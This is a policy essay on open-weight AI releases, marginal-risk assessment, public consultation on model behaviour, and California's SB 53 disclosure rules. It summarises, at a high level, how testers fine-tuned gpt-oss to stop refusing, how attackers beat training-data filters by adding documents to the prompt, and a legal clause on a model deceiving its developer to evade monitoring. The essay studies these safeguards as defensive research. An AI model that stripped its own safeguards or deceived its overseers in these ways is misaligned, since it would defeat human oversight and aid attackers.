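Opponents reply that attackers get the same model, and that nobody can watch what they do with it. Attackers also don't have to wait long for a capable open model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos Preview model to chosen organisations because of its hacking ability, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was comparable five months later. *GLM-5.3*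 (Blanco, 2026) reports that on one test the Chinese model built working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview.

The evidence of actual harm is harder to interpret. Blanco also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Zhipu published it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, especially if he ran it on his own computers. Around the same time, hackers breached several large South Korean banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The general rise in AI-assisted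 attacks since September makes it likely that open models are contributing, but doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without them.

### Does downloading a model give people control of it?

Developers often describe releasing model weights as democratising AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the phrase: democratising use (letting more people use AI), development (letting more people build or adapt it), profits (spreading the money it makes) and governance (giving more people influence over decisions about it). It argues that these goals can conflict, and that developers shouldn't equate any of them with publishing a model.

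Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but most people can use the model only if a company runs it for them. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. The release still widens use, because many companies can offer the same model and compete on price.

Publishing weights also widens development, though less than the word "open" suggests. An engineer can fine-tune Kimi K3, but she doesn't get the data and computers needed to train a rival from scratch. As for profits, *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot attached a restrictive licence. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a wider shift among Chinese developers towards licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

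The release gave the public no say in governance. Moonshot chose what data to use, what the model should refuse and when to publish. People who downloaded the weights can overrule some of those choices on their own copies, but this doesn't give citizens collective control over what others do with theirs. Customers who dislike a closed model can switch to an open one, but a bank's customers can't opt out of the risk that someone will use the open model to rob them.

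Publication can reduce public control. If a country decides after a year of debate that a model should not be available, it can order a company to switch off a hosted service, but it can't recall thousands of private copies of the weights. But keeping the weights closed leaves the company in charge rather than the public, unless the law provides otherwise. Seger and colleagues' distinction therefore undermines the argument that openness is democratic in itself, without showing that secrecy is any better. People could democratically decide to publish a model or to withhold it.

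### Asking how much risk a release adds

Both sides of the debate over publishing model weights can find examples that support their view, so they needed a common way to measure risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools and information.

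1. Identify the threat. Who would do what to whom? Here, criminals would use an open model to write emails tailored to each victim.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Criminals already send such emails, and some write them well.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as spam filters and browsers that warn about fake websites.
4. Look for evidence of the added risk. Does the open model let criminals deceive more people than they could with a search engine, a closed model or a hired writer?
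5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. Filters that judge a link's destination will still work however well the criminal writes.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The estimate might assume, for example, that criminals don't also automate the conversation that follows the first email.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most skipped some of the steps. One 2023 experiment asked participants to seek a language model's help in obtaining the 1918 flu virus. A version without safeguards helped them much more than a version that refused, but no group used only the internet, so the experiment couldn't show what the model added. The evidence of added risk was much stronger for sexual images made without the subject's consent, where open image models had plainly made abuse easier and defences were poor.

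Under the framework, people who predict disaster must say what they are comparing a release with. One weakness is that the comparison changes over time. If every developer publishes a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each release adds little risk, but the total can still become large. The framework also measures only what can go wrong after one decision, while a regulator might reasonably want to ask how much risk it will accept from all open models together.

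### The American decision to wait and watch

In Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, President Biden asked for a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) invited public comments and received more than 300. In July 2024 it recommended that the government not restrict the publication of weights for the time being.

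The NTIA thought there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It therefore proposed that the government repeatedly collect evidence about the risks and benefits of open models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one, possibly by restricting access to a particular class of models. The approach relied heavily on the idea of marginal risk.

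President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). His administration's AI plan that July went further than the NTIA by encouraging open-weight models. By September 2026 Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

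Some monitoring still took place. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 and released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never took full control of the program, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

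The two institutes gave the public a useful measurement before the release became final, which is much of what the NTIA had wanted. They had no authority over a company in Beijing, so if the results had been worse, they could have warned people but not kept the weights off the internet.

### Attacking a model before releasing it

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Testing the models only as released wasn't enough, because attackers could alter them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore altered the models as an attacker might and tested the results before release.

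They trained the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters, to stop refusing. Then they tried to make it as dangerous as they could. For biology, they rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they gave it a programming environment and trained it on security puzzles. They compared the result with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" danger level in both fields.

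The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both biology and hacking. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to publish. Outside experts reviewed the method before the release.

This was a much better test than asking a model dangerous questions and counting refusals, because it assumed the safeguards would fail. It still depended on attackers being no more inventive than Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI had more skill and computing power than most criminals, but criminals have more time. People can attach an old model to new tools, or train it with methods that nobody knew when it was released, and by then the developer can't reverse its decision to publish the weights.

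### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

If people can train refusals away, a developer might do better to ensure that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used all the text for some models, and for others they first removed documents related to biological threats.

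Their filter worked in two stages. The first checked every document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". More than 90 percent of documents passed at this stage because they contained fewer than two such terms. A small language model that the researchers had trained to recognise hazardous biology then checked the rest and flagged those to remove. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist had caught, 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training phase.

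A multiple-choice test measured the effect, using harmless questions that cover knowledge close to what a weapon maker would need. One sample question is about the H5N1 mutations from the bird flu papers. Because the journals published these mutations, any company that trains a model on the open internet can include them in its training data.

Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of this material, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. More importantly, this reduction substantially withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

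But the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it into the prompt, as a search tool would. Another technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped against this. An attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents defeated every defence the researchers tried. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as the models they tested, and a larger model may be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

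Filtering therefore seems most useful when the danger comes from specific facts that are hard to find elsewhere. The method doesn't have to be secret, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models, data and code. A determined attacker gains little from knowing which ordinary biology papers were left out of the training data.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried something similar for hacking skills with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model vastly larger than O'Brien and colleagues'. It announced the model that month and, in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, promised to release the full weights by 4 November. The company had noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. Security material had been included in the general programming data and in exercises used in the later stages of training.

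Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed the security-related material from both sources but kept the ordinary programming tasks. Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

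A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, while the version Moonshot released solved 81 percent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the filter, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over its predecessor. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

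The effect may be modest because hacking depends mostly on programming skill. A model can't deduce the results of a virology experiment from general knowledge, but it may be able to work out how to exploit a program from general knowledge of how programs manage memory. Moonshot would probably have had to make the model worse at programming to make it much worse at hacking, and programming is a large part of what its customers want.

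Moonshot defended the release by saying that it aimed not to publish open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a kind of marginal-risk argument, but the comparison is too generous. A criminal using a closed model has to get past the provider's filters and may lose his account, whereas a downloaded model has no such supervision. The fairer comparison is with other open models.

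K3.1 Pro also passes that comparison. It scored 81 percent on Moonshot's test, while DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent, so an attacker who could download V4.1-Flash would gain little from K3.1 Pro. But K3.1 Pro scored nearly 48 points higher than Kimi K3, so whoever picks the baseline largely decides the answer. A rule that lets every developer match the most dangerous model already available restrains only the developer that would be first to release a more dangerous one.

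The episode also shows that openness about a model differs from openness about a decision. Moonshot published the weights and was unusually frank about what the filter had and hadn't achieved. Anyone with enough computing power can study the published model, which scored 81 percent, but only Moonshot can study the version that scored 90.5. It would be perverse to demand that the company publish that more dangerous version so that outsiders could check how much safer the published one is. An outside evaluator could instead compare the two under structured access.

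### Who asked the public?

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they began in April by sending letters to companies, and examined documents from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery service DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

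The chairs concluded that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that the United States lacked a competitive alternative. They worried about the models' hacking abilities and about behaviour that ordinary tests might miss. They also feared that China could let American firms build their products on cheap models, then raise prices or cut off access to new versions. They wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

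Those recommendations implicitly accept that open weights will remain available. The chairs' complaint was largely about whose models Americans use. But one of their concerns matters to the public regardless of its views on China. Anyone can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product, so customers may not know whose AI is handling their bookings or bank messages. A company could tell them whose model it uses without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

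The investigation was only partly open. The chairs relied on classified briefings and on closed-door roundtables with agencies, companies and academics, and their report has a classified annex. Readers can judge the claim that Chinese models are cheap and popular, but for some of the security claims they have to trust the chairs, who are at least accountable to voters.

No developer appears to have consulted the public before any of these releases. OpenAI worked with research groups on GPT-2 and consulted experts on gpt-oss. Zhipu itself decided to delay the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. A researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed no Chinese laboratory had done this before. Governments have consulted more widely, but only about general rules. The NTIA's invitation to comment was open to everyone,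 and Baptista reported that China asked for public comments in October 2026 on draft rules that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware. Such invitations mainly attract companies, academics and campaigners who already follow the subject.

A panel of residents like the one in Cambridge could have debated Moonshot's principle without seeing any exploits. Its members would have needed the test scores, an explanation of the baselines and someone to argue each side. They would also have needed more time. The Cambridge panel took four months, but Moonshot allowed twelve days between announcing K3.1 Pro and its deadline for publishing the weights.

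## Asking the public how AI models should behave

AI developers have asked the public how a chatbot should answer people, such as when it should refuse or whether it should take sides in an argument. They have not asked whether to release a model. Taiwan's government has asked citizens how online platforms should handle falsehoods made with AI.

### A thousand Americans write a constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI, in which the model learns by judging possible answers against a list of principles, known as a constitution. Anthropic's staff had chosen the principles, but in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried letting the public choose them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

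The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a trial without that filter had produced poor data. They told participants that their answers would become rules for training a chatbot. Participants then used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own but can't reply to one another. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.

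The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They also removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant from the submissions, which left 275 statements. They cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. Models now work as agents and can send emails, so whether they should report illegal activity is a real question, and some people would say yes.

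To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. Each statement then received a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's. If 95 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.38. If the first group is twice as large as the second, that statement fails even though 77 percent of all participants agree with it.

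The law paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is nonetheless a kind of majority rule. This is true of the scoring method only when a minority is too small to form a group of its own. If 3 percent of each group belong to a religious minority and reject a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.94 and goes into the constitution.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the other declined to answer. The public's model also showed less social bias in all nine categories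 of a standard test, and the two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

Public input can change a model without making it less capable. It is less certain that the model does what the public asked, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely it followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers still hadn't investigated this for individual principles. The participants also voted on each principle separately, and nobody asked them what the model should do when two principles conflict.

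The result didn't bind Anthropic. In March 2024 the company announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 consultation

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants, under the name Democratic Inputs to AI, for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. It said from the start that the results would not be binding, at least for now.

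One of the ten teams published *Democratic Policy Development Using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023). The team asked Americans how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn points of agreement into draft guidelines, which experts and members of the public revised. Between 75 and 81 percent of participants supported the final versions. That is impressive for subjects as divisive as vaccines, although a process designed to find agreement will tend to produce the rules that the fewest people object to.

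OpenAI later ran a consultation on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person looked at between 5 and 20 requests that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. They did this without reading the Model Spec.

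OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The model agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement is weaker evidence that the Model Spec matches participants' views than it seems, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. The model may sometimes have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec.

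Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Amendments to rules higher in the document's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, but it published their answers, so outsiders can check how it interpreted them.

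OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this kind of consultation as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI. A survey may not be enough to do that when the company picks the questions and decides which answers to accept.

Some newer work is about using AI to consult more people. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should support citizens' discussions but leave the decisions to them. It acknowledges that the components have worked in carefully designed settings but not yet reliably elsewhere. Governments are also experimenting. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites Washington, D.C., which uses an online platform to involve residents in its AI policy.

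### An afternoon in Taiwan

On 23 March 2024, 447 people in Taiwan met online to discuss how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", which roughly means keeping falsehoods and fakes from misleading people. The Ministry of Digital Affairs ran the event with a Taiwanese university and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

The organisers had sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, and fewer than 1 percent of the recipients gave valid replies. From those who did, the organisers chose a sample that resembled the population in age, gender and region, but not in education. Only 11.7 percent of participants had no education beyond high school, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*.

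Participants received a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, which the project team wrote with advice from a panel of seven academics and other experts. They also watched two videos of about four and a half minutes, split into 44 groups of about ten, and then questioned eight experts. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, later recalled that people had "chimed in with their ideas" and had to persuade the rest of the table before an idea could advance. In the ministry's account, the organisers had a larger role than Tang describes, because they had drawn up the policy options beforehand.

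Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion. Afterwards, 85.3 percent agreed that platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2 percent agreed that the government should. The ministry could have cited the assembly in support of either policy. The largest change was in support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content, which fell from about 83 percent before the discussion to 55.6 percent afterwards.

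The ministry treated the results as a reference for officials, not as instructions. In April it discussed the public's concerns with large AI companies, which responded favourably to the idea of submitting their models to a government evaluation centre. It also pointed out that the results fitted a draft anti-fraud law that would require advertisements to disclose deepfakes. Fake celebrity advertisements were already a familiar problem, so the law and the assembly may both have been responding to the same scams.

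### The questions nobody asked

| Exercise | Question | Who set the choices | Who decided what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | What principles should a chatbot follow? | Participants, within limits set by moderators | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | What rules should AI systems follow? | Ten outside teams | OpenAI |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | How should platforms and government deal with AI falsehoods? | The organisers, with expert advice | The government and legislature |
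| OpenAI's consultation, 2025 | Which of these four answers is best? | OpenAI | OpenAI |

None of these exercises covered whether a company should train, release or pause a more capable model, or how well it should protect the model's weights. The Taiwanese assembly came closest when it considered whether the government should suspend AI systems that violate information integrity standards until they are reviewed and corrected, and 83.5 percent agreed. That proposal was about misleading content rather than weapons or hacking, but it addressed what should happen if a system fails a test, as a question about dangerous models would need to.

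Companies decide how much risk is acceptable, usually in documents called safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for consultation because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable.

### A minister who published everything

Tang joined Taiwan's cabinet in October 2016 as a minister without portfolio and brought a practice called radical transparency. Tang recorded meetings, let everyone present correct the transcript, and then put it online. Anyone, including homeless people, could visit Tang's office on Wednesdays if they agreed to have the transcript published. Tang later put the total at more than 1,000 meetings with 4,700 people.

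The published material included drafts, which Taiwan's freedom of information law normally keeps confidential. Tang relied on an exception for disclosures that serve the public good. Tang wanted citizens to see why the government was considering a policy while they could still influence it.

Tang reportedly took the job on condition of not handling state secrets. A September 2018 interview with Tang, published on archive.tw (2018), largely supports this, but there Tang described the lack of access as a consequence of another condition. Tang's three working conditions were radical transparency, neither giving nor taking orders, and freedom to work anywhere. Because the first allowed Tang to publish everything that came across the desk, Tang said, "I don't have any access to state secrets". Tang has also said that the three conditions emerged from a month of public consultation, which comes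 close to Thompson's second-order publicity, the idea that the public should accept the rule on secrecy.

This arrangement protected secrets by keeping them from Tang, so other people had to make any decision that depended on secret information. Tang told the interviewers that the rest of government tolerated the experiment partly because Tang never demanded that the Ministry of Defence work the same way. If an AI regulator had to publish everything it saw, companies and security agencies would have good reason to show it nothing hazardous. The regulator could write rules about dangerous models, but someone else would have to find out whether a model had broken them.

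In August 2022, Taiwan set up the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which included a cybersecurity agency, and put Tang in charge. To be transparent, the ministry had to separate public material from secret material. Its rules for visitors, *數位發展部唐鳳部長訪賓拜會處理原則*, covered companies, journalists and others who came to discuss its work. Staff had to record and publish each meeting, and they turned away anyone who refused. But visitors had ten days to correct a transcript, and the ministry removed anything the law required it to keep secret. The rules exempted officials and foreign diplomats.

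Satoshi Narihara, a Japanese scholar of information law, asked Tang about the tension in *Conversation with Katherine Chen, Narihara Satoshi, Koichi Nakano, Matsudaira Tokujin*, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Tang replied that the government may keep operations secret, and that the aim is to give everyone the full context of how it makes policy. Narihara then raised a harder case, in which a government chooses its response to disinformation or cyberattacks based on evidence it can't reveal. On cyberattacks, Tang answered that transparency doesn't extend to the network addresses an attacker would need. A government can easily withhold those because citizens don't need them to judge a policy, but in Narihara's case it would be withholding the reason for the policy.

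*Audrey Tang and Helene Landemore on Taiwan's Digital Democracy*, from the research centre GovAI, calls Taiwan an exciting example of "structured transparency", by which GovAI means letting people make good use of information without enabling misuse. Its examples are the regulation of Uber and of financial technology. These cases show that a government can discuss a contentious policy in public, but they involved little information that an attacker would want.

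### Do questions of value need secret information?

One way to divide the work is to have citizens decide questions of value, because these don't require hazardous information. The exercises above mostly support this. People can say whether a chatbot should take sides in politics, or how it should treat disabled users, without such information.

But participants may need other facts that only the company has. OpenAI's internal reviewers considered whether a permissive rule might allow manipulation on a massive scale, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. The participants had judged conversations one at a time. OpenAI gives the example of erotica, which they assessed without considering children's safety or users' emotional dependence on the model. A company could put most of this information into a briefing without helping anyone do harm.

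Questions about dangerous subjects are harder. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a certain toxin works. Refusing would frustrate medical students, but answering may help a poisoner. A citizen can decide how to balance these risks without seeing the answer, but she needs to know roughly how many honest users ask such questions and how much the answer would help a criminal. The company may also have reason to keep the exact wording of the resulting rule secret, since a criminal could phrase his request to stay just within it.

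*Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that members of the public should agree on what they want a model to achieve, and that experts should then write detailed rules to achieve it. The method was tried on conversations about mental health, but it would also suit hazardous subjects, because the public could set the aim openly and only the experts would need to see the dangerous details.

### Can citizens set a limit on risk?

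How much danger is acceptable, and for what benefit, is also partly a question of value. Some invented numbers show how far a summary could take a citizens' panel. Suppose that a new model would speed up medical research and save ten lives a year. It would also raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Evaluators tell the panel that the increase is 1 in 1,000:

expected deaths per year = 1,000 × 0.001 = 1

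On average, the model saves ten lives for each death it causes. The panel might still reject it, because people can reasonably fear one disaster more than the same number of separate deaths. The panel's members don't need to know which pathogen or technique the attacker would use to make this judgment.

Now suppose the evaluators disagree, with estimates ranging from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. At the upper end, the model leads to 30 deaths a year, and releasing it looks like a mistake even to someone who only counts deaths. The panel has to decide whom to believe, and the evidence it needs may be in the secret details of the tests. A summary is therefore enough when every plausible estimate leads to the same decision. Otherwise, whoever can see the evidence effectively makes the choice.

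Citizens could avoid part of this problem by setting the limit before anyone tests the model. They might bar a company from releasing a model that raises the risk of such an attack by more than 1 in 1,000, and require it to assume the worst credible estimate if evaluators disagree. People with access to the details would then apply the rule, but the citizens would already have made the value judgment and decided who bears the burden of uncertainty.

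The greater obstacle is that nobody can yet supply good estimates of the risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. Methods for combining separate risks into a judgment about the whole system remain underdeveloped. A panel of citizens could still understand a capability threshold, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a known weapon, and say what precautions a company should take once a model reaches it. The Cambridge panel of 1976 had no reliable probabilities either, and responded by demanding extra precautions.

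*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. These polls indicate that many people take the danger seriously, but not how much of it they would accept in return for new medicines.

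A panel would also need time to make an unfamiliar danger concrete. Tang said in the 2018 interview that public consultation works badly on remote technical subjects, because people can't agree on the facts or draw on their own experience. Tang's office was experimenting with virtual reality so people could experience a possible future before debating it.

### Who writes the summary?

The main objection is that whoever writes the summary can steer the result by mentioning one danger first, describing one benefit vividly, or omitting an option. In the Taiwanese vote on disclosing algorithms, support fell by 27.5 percentage points in an afternoon. Participants may have learned that disclosure would help scammers evade detection, and sensibly changed their minds. Or the handbook may have presented the case against disclosure more persuasively than the case for it. Surveys before and after the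 event can't distinguish between these explanations.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. A participant who distrusted the Taiwanese handbook could check it online. But if a company summarises a confidential test of whether its model can help build a weapon, citizens have nothing to compare the summary with.

Huang and colleagues reply that the 21 statements they started their exercise with probably made little difference among 275. That is plausible, because participants could add whatever they thought was missing. The argument doesn't apply to a secret test, where citizens can't supply the missing facts. It also leaves out the moderators, who had more power than the people who wrote the starting statements.

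Another reply is to have opponents write the briefing together. Tang recalled that the interested parties spent a month agreeing on a title before Taiwan held an online consultation on UberX, Uber's ride service. They settled on a description of people without professional licences carrying passengers for money, and avoided the phrase "sharing economy". For a dangerous model, the developer and one of its critics could each draft a summary after reading the same confidential evidence. Where they disagreed, the panel would see both versions. This works only if the developer lets a real critic read the evidence.

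Panel members can also question witnesses, as the Cambridge residents did. Taiwan's participants chose their own questions, though the organisers chose the experts. A good question can reveal that a summary has left something out, even if the witness can't disclose what it is.

Organisers could also measure how much the briefing matters by writing two honest versions, giving each to half the groups at random, and comparing the votes. With about 220 people in each half, as Taiwan could have had, a gap of more than about ten percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. In practice the threshold would be somewhat higher, because people at the same table influence one another. If both halves reached the same decision, the accusation of steering would be much weaker.

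Finally, defenders of citizens' panels can point out that ministers and company directors also depend on whoever briefs them, because they rarely read test results in full. This is a good argument against leaving decisions to busy officials on the ground that they are better informed, but a biased summary could still mislead a panel.

None of these remedies helps if the organisers leave out the important questions. A company could hold a balanced consultation on political jokes every month without ever asking about its next release. To prevent that, a panel would need the right to choose some of its own questions, and the developer would have to answer them by a fixed date.

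## Laws that require publication and allow redaction

Since January 2026, California has required AI developers to publish answers to a fixed list of questions. New York's RAISE Act, a newer Illinois law and a European code of practice contain similar provisions. All four have to specify what developers may leave out and who can check that they leave out nothing more.

### What California makes developers publish

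The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Information that a model provides doesn't count if people could get much the same information from a source other than an AI model.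 This tests marginal risk against a fixed baseline, so a developer can't dismiss a danger because a rival's model would give the same answer. Moonshot used roughly that argument to defend Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic
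- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one
- its use of outside assessors
- the protection of unreleased weights
- the risks of using models inside the company

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore comply with the law by publishing a framework with reckless thresholds, but its critics can at least read the thresholds and object.

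Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. The report includes information such as the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved.

The developer may publish this report on the day it releases the model. In that case, people can object to the results only after the release, which the developer cannot undo if it has published the weights. The developer does not need to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally.

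### What only the state receives

The law requires large developers to report on internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services instead of to the public. They must give the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use themselves, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The clause on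 stolen weights applies only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so it would not require a company to report the theft of even its most dangerous model before someone was hurt.

The California Public Records Act normally lets people request documents from state agencies. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' whistleblower reports from that Act. The exemption covers the whole document, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are only a handful of large developers, the office will find it hard to give much detail without identifying one.

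California's constitution requires a law restricting access to officials' records to include findings on what interest the restriction protects and why. The legislature found that these reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This comes close to Thompson's second-order publicity, because elected representatives adopted the secrecy rule openly and gave a reason for it. But the possibility that some reports contain hazardous details doesn't justify barring the public from requesting the harmless parts, or an exemption that never expires.

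The law also prevents local governments from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A Californian city therefore could not regulate those risks at an AI company the way Cambridge regulated recombinant DNA research at Harvard.

### What a developer may remove

Developers may redact documents they publish under SB 53 where "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Protecting trade secrets is the commercial reason for secrecy, while cybersecurity, public safety and national security mostly fall under the misuse reason.

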